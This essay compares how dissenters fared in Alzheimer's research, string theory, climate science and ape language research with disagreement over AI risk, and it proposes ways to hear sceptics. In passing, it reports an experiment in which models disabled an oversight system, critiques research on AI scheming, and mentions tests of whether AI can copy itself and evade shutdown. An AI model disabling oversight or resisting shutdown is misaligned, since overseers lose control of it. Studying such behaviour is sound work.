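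A minority of hostile reviewers is enough to produce this result. Suppose a third of reviewers reject anything that contradicts the main theory, and a proposal needs approval from all four of its reviewers. A proposal that contradicts the theory would then avoid hostile reviewers only about 20% of the time. A researcher with an unusual estimate of AI risk does better with a fund that lets any one of its grantmakers approve a proposal.

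Leading amyloid researchers denied suppressing anyone. Paul Aisen told Begley that money had been short and that reviewers had rightly chosen the most promising studies. Dennis Selkoe agreed that nobody had set out to block other approaches, but had no doubt that broader research would have brought more progress. In Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a scientist whom a recent book had named as a member of the cabal rejected the label, explaining that they had chosen genetics because it requires no assumptions about a disease's cause. They could all be sincere, and the bioethicist Simon Kolstoe instead blames competitive funding, which sends money to whoever argues best that their own approach is promising, so people become entrenched in it.

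Drug trials have since counted against the strongest form of the theory. In 2022 a drug called lecanemab removed amyloid and slowed patients' decline, but by so little that their carers might not notice, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022). In April 2026 a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants found that anti-amyloid drugs made no meaningful difference to patients, according to Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*. Many specialists objected. Fifteen of the trials had tested drugs that failed or were withdrawn by their makers, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), so the average may hide a modest benefit from the two approved drugs.

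The dissenters were right that removing amyloid would not be enough, but their own theories have had mixed results. Some had wanted more work on another protein, tau. In mid-stage trial results from November 2026, patients who took a drug aimed at tau declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who started on a placebo, according to *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). The difference was about one point on an 18-point scale, and other researchers still have to confirm it. Itzhaki's theory did much worse. *Anti-HSV med falls flat in Alzheimer's disease trial* (Dela Cruz, 2026) reports that patients who took a herpes drug for 78 weeks deteriorated by 10.86 points on a test of mental ability, compared with 6.92 for those on a placebo. The trial's researchers could not say whether treating the infection much earlier might prevent the disease (Columbia University Irving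 Medical Center, 2025).

The same applies to AI risk. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in the usual argument for a 30% estimate has not shown that the risk is 1%, and her colleagues can accept that the argument is flawed without accepting the lower estimate.

Like Alzheimer's research, AI safety also has few large funders, whose interests can shape what everyone works on. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models) "misguided". He attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of this work when the article appeared, so employers in AI safety may change direction faster than Alzheimer's funders did.

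### String theory's critics

According to string theory, the basic ingredients of nature are tiny vibrating strings. Many physicists took it up in the 1980s as the best hope of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics. Testing it directly might take energies about a million billion times higher than the most powerful particle collider can reach, so no experiment has confirmed or refuted it.

In 2006, Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* and Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong* brought the dispute over string theory to the public. Woit's title refers to his complaint that the theory makes no predictions that could turn out false. Smolin argued that groupthink and hiring practices had protected it. He wrote that in 15 years American research universities had appointed only three assistant professors who worked on other approaches to quantum gravity, all in one research group.

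The string theorist Joseph Polchinski answered both books in a 2007 review. He thought physicists had chosen string theory for its achievements, and that Smolin gave too much weight to sociology. One of its main achievements is a mathematical link between certain theories with gravity and others without it, which physicists have used to study black holes and very hot nuclear matter. Smolin's count of jobs can't settle who was right, because string theorists would fill a department whether everyone had judged the theory the most promising or young physicists had followed the jobs.

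Neither Smolin nor Woit had to leave his post to criticize string theory. Smolin worked at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, which BlackBerry entrepreneur Mike Lazaridis had helped found with a large donation, and Woit taught in a mathematics department. A postdoctoral researcher who needed a string theorist's recommendation would have had much more to lose. In AI, Narayanan and Kapoor are in a similar position to Smolin because they can develop a rival view at their own non-profit.

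Of the four fields, string theory is most like AI safety in lacking a decisive test. The main difference is urgency. Physicists can leave the question open for another century without harming anyone, but governments have to decide what to do about AI before they know whose estimate is right.

### Judith Curry leaves her university

Judith Curry ran the school of earth and atmospheric sciences at the Georgia Institute of Technology for more than a decade. She accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet but thinks most of her colleagues are too confident about how much. In 2018 she and Nicholas Lewis estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually raise temperatures by roughly 1.5 to 1.7°C. In 2021 the UN's climate panel gave a best estimate of 3°C.

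Curry stated her doubts on a blog and in testimony to Congress, often at the invitation of Republicans. At the start of 2017 she gave up her tenured post, explaining on her blog that she no longer knew what to tell students about coping with the "craziness" of the field. She could move to a weather and climate forecasting company that she had already helped to found. She kept voicing her doubts after leaving. In 2025 she was one of five authors of a US Department of Energy report that questioned mainstream views of climate change, and more than 85 scientists wrote a long rebuttal.

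The consensus Curry criticised has held up well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. Ten closely matched the observed temperatures, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. This is strong evidence against the idea that climate scientists had talked one another into a false alarm, though it doesn't prove Curry wrong about the exact effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

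Curry's case shows why a field's treatment of dissenters is a poor guide to who is right. Climate scientists could have been unfair to her and correct about the climate. They also had a reason to be hostile even if their theory was strong, because politicians were using her doubts to argue against cutting emissions. An AI safety researcher with a low risk estimate might get a cold reception for the same reason if AI companies quoted her to argue against regulation.

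Climate scientists and AI safety researchers both forecast dangers that would be expensive to prevent, and critics accuse both of exaggerating them for money. But climate scientists have well-tested physics and some 150 years of temperature records. The evidence for AI risk is much weaker, and AI safety researchers make it look stronger than it is when they compare AI sceptics to climate sceptics.

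### Terrace and the signing chimpanzee

In the ape language case, the dissenter started by believing that apes could learn language. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tell the story in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe much like a human child and taught her 132 signs. She is famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, said Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978, many researchers thought they would soon be talking to apes.

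Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that chimpanzees could learn language, and imagined taking his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. He recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs, but the videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. He had apparently learned that if he kept signing, he would eventually get what he wanted.

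Funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published his results. He kept his professorship, and Patterson went on working with Koko for decades with the help of private donors. Terrace was unusually persuasive because he had wanted the opposite result and because other scientists could watch the same films. His success might have discouraged imitators, since a researcher who knows that a negative finding could end her colleagues' grants, and perhaps her own, has a strong reason not to look for one.

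Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme. They object that it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks proper comparison conditions, and uses words such as "deceive" without making clear what would count as deception. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models then disabled a system meant to oversee them. This shows that models can act this way under strong instructions, but it is weaker evidence of how they would act without them.

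In mid-2025, Summerfield and colleagues argued that experiments on whether AI systems scheme were too weak to support a firm answer either way. They still think AI systems could well learn to scheme, because developers often reward the wrong behaviour by accident and because the text that models learn from is full of human scheming. They were criticising the field from inside it, as employees of a government body that studies such risks.

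The comparison with apes has limits. A chimpanzee's abilities stay roughly the same from one generation of researchers to the next, so Terrace's result still applied years later. AI models improve with every release, so a reassuring test of one may be weak evidence about its successor. However, researchers can run the same experiment on a model thousands of times, changing one instruction at a time, which nobody could do with Nim. A dissenter in AI safety can therefore hope to win the argument about scheming with evidence, as Terrace did.

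### Which dissenters people remember

Dissenters often compare themselves with people who turned out to be right. A common example is Barry Marshall, the Australian doctor who swallowed bacteria to show that they could inflame the stomach, and who shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering their role in ulcers. Dissenters who turned out to be wrong are less well known, and far fewer people could name a contributor to *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein*, a 1931 German book.

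Dissenters who were right are more likely to be remembered than those who were wrong, which makes dissent look more reliable than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 scientists reject their field's main theory and 50 of them are right. If later generations remember 60% of those who were right and 2% of those who were wrong, they remember 30 who were right and 19 who were wrong. About 61% of the remembered dissenters were right, compared with 5% of all dissenters.

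Two of the four disputes here are probably famous because the consensus ran into trouble. Begley's article appeared after a long series of amyloid drugs had failed. If the drugs had worked, few journalists would have looked for the people whose grant applications amyloid researchers had rejected. Cases chosen this way can't show how often a consensus is wrong, no matter how many are collected.

Correct dissenters can be forgotten too. One young scientist left Alzheimer's research for a safer subject after watching reviewers reject his supervisor's proposals. The historical record leaves out most mistaken dissenters and many who gave up before anyone could find out whether they were right, so dissenters' true success rate is unknown.

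### A test that comes too late

Alzheimer's researchers could eventually give a drug to patients and see whether they got better. Climate scientists could compare projections with measured temperatures, and Terrace could play back his films. AI safety researchers can test many smaller claims, such as how fast models are improving or whether a model will disable its monitoring, but they have no test that would settle the overall risk of catastrophe before one happens.

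Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one researcher puts the risk over the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 30%, and an outsider thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first researcher gives ten safe years a 99% chance, and the second gives them a 70% chance. If the ten years do pass safely, the outsider's probability that the first researcher is right should rise only from 50% to about 59%. The second researcher could fairly say that people had been lucky or had listened to the warnings.

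A dissenter who thinks the risk is small therefore can't expect the kind of result that embarrassed the amyloid researchers, even if she is right. One who thinks the risk is much larger than his colleagues do might get a decisive result, but if he is right about extinction, nobody will survive to acknowledge it. Any later history of the dispute will be written in a world where extinction did not happen, so its readers may find the alarmed researchers more foolish than they were.

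## Ways to make disagreement easier to hear

No experiment is likely to determine the overall risk of catastrophe in time to be useful, so AI safety researchers have to rely on one another's arguments, including those of colleagues who would rather keep quiet or leave. A remedy can reduce what dissenters lose by speaking up or improve their chance of being heard. If they leave anyway, it can at least help their colleagues learn why.

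### Paying for criticism

A prize compensates critics for some of their time and gives them a better chance of being heard, because judges have to read the entries. In 2022 the judges of effective altruism's Criticism and Red Teaming Contest awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. At least two judges scored each entry, which is more attention than an unknown critic can count on from a forum. Jennifer Lin won one of the three top prizes, worth $20,000, for questioning Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which many forum users trusted. But few other winners wrote about AI, and one forum user thought only four of the 31 had criticised effective altruism itself.

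A judge who read 170 of the contest's entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. Academics mostly attacked a version of the movement that was years out of date. The judge also thought that fundamental criticism takes about three years to change people, who by then have forgotten where it came from. That may be true, but someone could say the same in defense of a contest that had changed nobody's mind.

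Nuño Sempere sent one winning entry privately to the organisation it criticised, and the judges encouraged him to publish it if the organisation had not addressed the entry's main claims within 12 months. This seems a good compromise, because it spares the organisation a public argument but still gives it a reason to respond.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX, announced in advance how far an analysis would have to move its estimate of AI risk to win a prize. It put the chance of humans disastrously losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that AI able to do any human job arrives by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and the largest prize was $1.5 million. A panel of superforecasters would look for good entries that the fund had unfairly rejected.

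One reader pointed out that cutting the fund's 15% estimate to 1.5% would make AI safety grants a tenth as cost-effective, and so would showing that the problem was ten times as expensive to solve, but under the rules only the first would win a prize. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and nobody found out whether the fund would have changed its estimate. Nick Beckstead, who had supplied the fund's probabilities, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay anyone. Sceptical essays by Katja Grace and by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are still listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page.

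Beckstead suggested that entrants try Open Philanthropy's contest instead. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 entries and awarded two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Most of the winners argued for less alarm. One argued that AI had less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default, and another that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The announcement did not report any change in Open Philanthropy's estimates or grants. The judges disagreed with some of the conclusions they rewarded, so a prize did not mean that an essay had persuaded them.

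The prizes came to about $1,700 per entry. If an entry took 100 hours, that is $17 an hour, which would mean little to an engineer at an AI company but might help a theorist who lives on grants.

Criticism has had a more measurable effect in global health. In 2022, three researchers argued that GiveWell should treat the benefits of deworming as fading over time. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It then held its own contest, gave at least $500 to everyone whose entry met its criteria, and listed 100 suggestions to track its response to each.

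GiveWell publishes its estimates as spreadsheets, so a critic can change one figure and see how the total changes. A funder of AI safety could copy part of this by publishing the steps behind its risk estimate, then reporting after each contest which steps had changed. The funder would still lack anything like a deworming trial to check those steps against.

### Two months of structured debate

After the Persuasion Tournament, some readers suspected that the sceptics had never heard the best arguments for worrying about AI. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eight weeks of online discussion, with one-to-one calls every fortnight in which participants had to summarise each other's views.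 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would cause human extinction or start a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policy responses to AI, which had picked up after GPT-4 came out, so the debate contributed little even to this small convergence.

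Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Despite their different risk estimates, both thought that AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

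The two groups disagreed because they had different habits of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a 50% fall in population, the median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

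Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair whose estimates were 22.7 points apart, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

A made-up example shows why one finding may do so little to narrow a disagreement. A concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25% would move to 35% if testers found these abilities and to 15% if they didn't. A sceptic at 1% would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them, now 24 points, would shrink to 14.5 after a reassuring result but grow to 29.5 after an alarming one, because the alarming result would raise the concerned forecaster's estimate by 10 points and the sceptic's by only 4.5.

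Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This is reasonable if the peers have found new evidence, but if everyone waits for their peers, nobody will go first.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, so the sceptics' reluctance to raise their estimates is weaker evidence against the concerned group than one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought. That reader reasoned that a good argument should have persuaded able forecasters who had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. The sceptics did have less at stake than people who had built careers on the danger.

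Debates of this kind rarely produce converts in other subjects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Even so, 27 of them would do it again, and most thought the research was better than their usual work. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey missed anyone who had quit.

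The AI debate took roughly 1,200 hours of the participants' time, if the medians were typical. That is a lot of time for a debate that changed almost nobody's estimate, but it gave outsiders a clear account of what the two sides disagree about.

### Asking people who stayed and people who left

Researchers will sometimes disagree openly when asked. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, many of whom he quoted by name, and found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. Seven accepted, at least partly, the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. But he missed people at both ends of the range of opinion, because everyone he interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously and nobody from Yudkowsky's research institute was available.

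An anonymous survey could capture more of the disagreement if it included former staff. In the earlier invented field of 100 researchers, ten people with estimates of 2% left, and the mean among the other 90 rose from 26.4% to 29.1%. Suppose a survey gets replies from 54 of those who stayed and two of those who left. The plain average is 28.1%, only one percentage point below the mean among those who stayed. If the organisers know how many people left, they can weight the leavers' answers to match their share of the original field, which brings the average back to 26.4%. They would need lists of former staff from employers, and the two who replied would have to be typical of the ten.

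Survey researchers have a method for people who don't trust a promise of anonymity. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they think the usual estimate is far too high. If 60 out of 100 say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin, so about ten of the other 50, or 20%, think the estimate is far too high. Only a "no" reveals what someone believes, and people who think the estimate is far too high never have to give one. Their "yes" might just mean heads, which removes most of the risk of voicing disagreement. But the coin also makes the result much less precise. With 100 replies, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 39%, so the method would be useless in a small organisation.

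Exit interviews make a departure more informative. An outside interviewer should get franker answers than a manager, especially if the employer sees only combined results. In the invented organisation described earlier, 60 dissenters and 84 other people left, so someone who left silently had a 42% chance of being a dissenter. Suppose that 70% of the dissenters tell an interviewer they disagreed about the risk, and that 5% of the others say the same because it sounds principled. Someone who reports disagreement then has a 91% chance of being a dissenter, and someone who doesn't has an 18% chance.

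A non-profit that loses two people a year can't publish even combined results without identifying them, so several organisations would have to share an interviewer. People who need a reference may still give a safe answer, and asking them again a year later might help. A short questionnaire could look like this:

1. When you joined, what chance did you give of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100? What chance do you give now?
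2. What would you say now if you ignored the fact that other people disagree with you?
3. What do you think a typical colleague would say?
4. Divide 100 points among your reasons for leaving: your view of the risk, disagreement about how to reduce it, pay, burnout, conflict with particular people, family, and anything else.
5. Would you still have left if your risk estimate had been the same as your colleagues'? If your new job paid no more than this one? If you had felt rested? If you had had a different manager?
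6. Whom did you tell that you disagreed, and what did they do? If you told nobody, why not?
7. Which of these answers may we publish, and may we use your name?

The fifth question is the most useful for separating the causes. Suppose a researcher's estimate has fallen from 20% to 5% and her new job pays twice as much. Her first answer makes it look as if she left over the risk. But if she says she would have taken the job even at her old estimate, and would have stayed for equal pay, the money is a better explanation. The third question identifies people who disagreed from the beginning and never changed their minds. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones, so their answers may be inaccurate. The interviewer could avoid this by asking the first question when people join and keeping the answers sealed until they leave.

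Readers can check an anonymous former employee's arithmetic, but not her claim that her managers privately think the risk is 1%. An interviewer could confirm that she worked there and look for a second witness, but might still be unable to tell a malicious story from a true one.

### Giving sceptics time and a vote

Independent evaluators can help a dissenter whose usual funder dislikes her proposal. According to Manifund, 12 evaluators made recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, two of them anonymously. An anonymous evaluator can support an unpopular applicant without annoying friends, but applicants can't check that evaluator for conflicts of interest. The round also showed how evaluators can lose their independence. The organisers admitted that they had not processed some recommended grants and that some evaluators had objected to how the round was run.

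Lightcone Commons gives some people a budget for immediate grants that need no one else's agreement. A funder could give a similar budget to someone who thinks the usual risk estimates are much too high. If that person could only argue in meetings, colleagues might listen politely and ignore them, as officials did with George Ball.

Long grants would help more with sceptics' lack of time to develop their objections. Funding five researchers at $150,000 a year each for five years would cost $3.75 million, about 0.2% of what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. The five could work for about 50,000 hours on the case against high estimates, compared with the 500 hours that a hundred sceptics put in in the earlier invented example. A grant that the funder can't withdraw also removes much of the risk of speaking, at least until it runs out.

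Open Philanthropy has supported work that challenges its views. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. It later awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for the Persuasion Tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. However, the institute studies disagreement in general and does not employ people to argue that the risk is low.

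People who do have that job may find it hard to change their minds. Suppose a researcher starts at 1% and, after three years' work, decides that the risk is 15%. If her funder wants a sceptic, she has to hide her new estimate or lose her income. Most AI safety researchers have the same problem in reverse, since their jobs depend on the danger being serious. A funder could choose people for the quality of their objections and pay them for four years regardless of what they conclude, with no chance of renewal, so that they would gain nothing by pleasing the funder. But they would all need new jobs when the funding ended, often from employers they had criticised.
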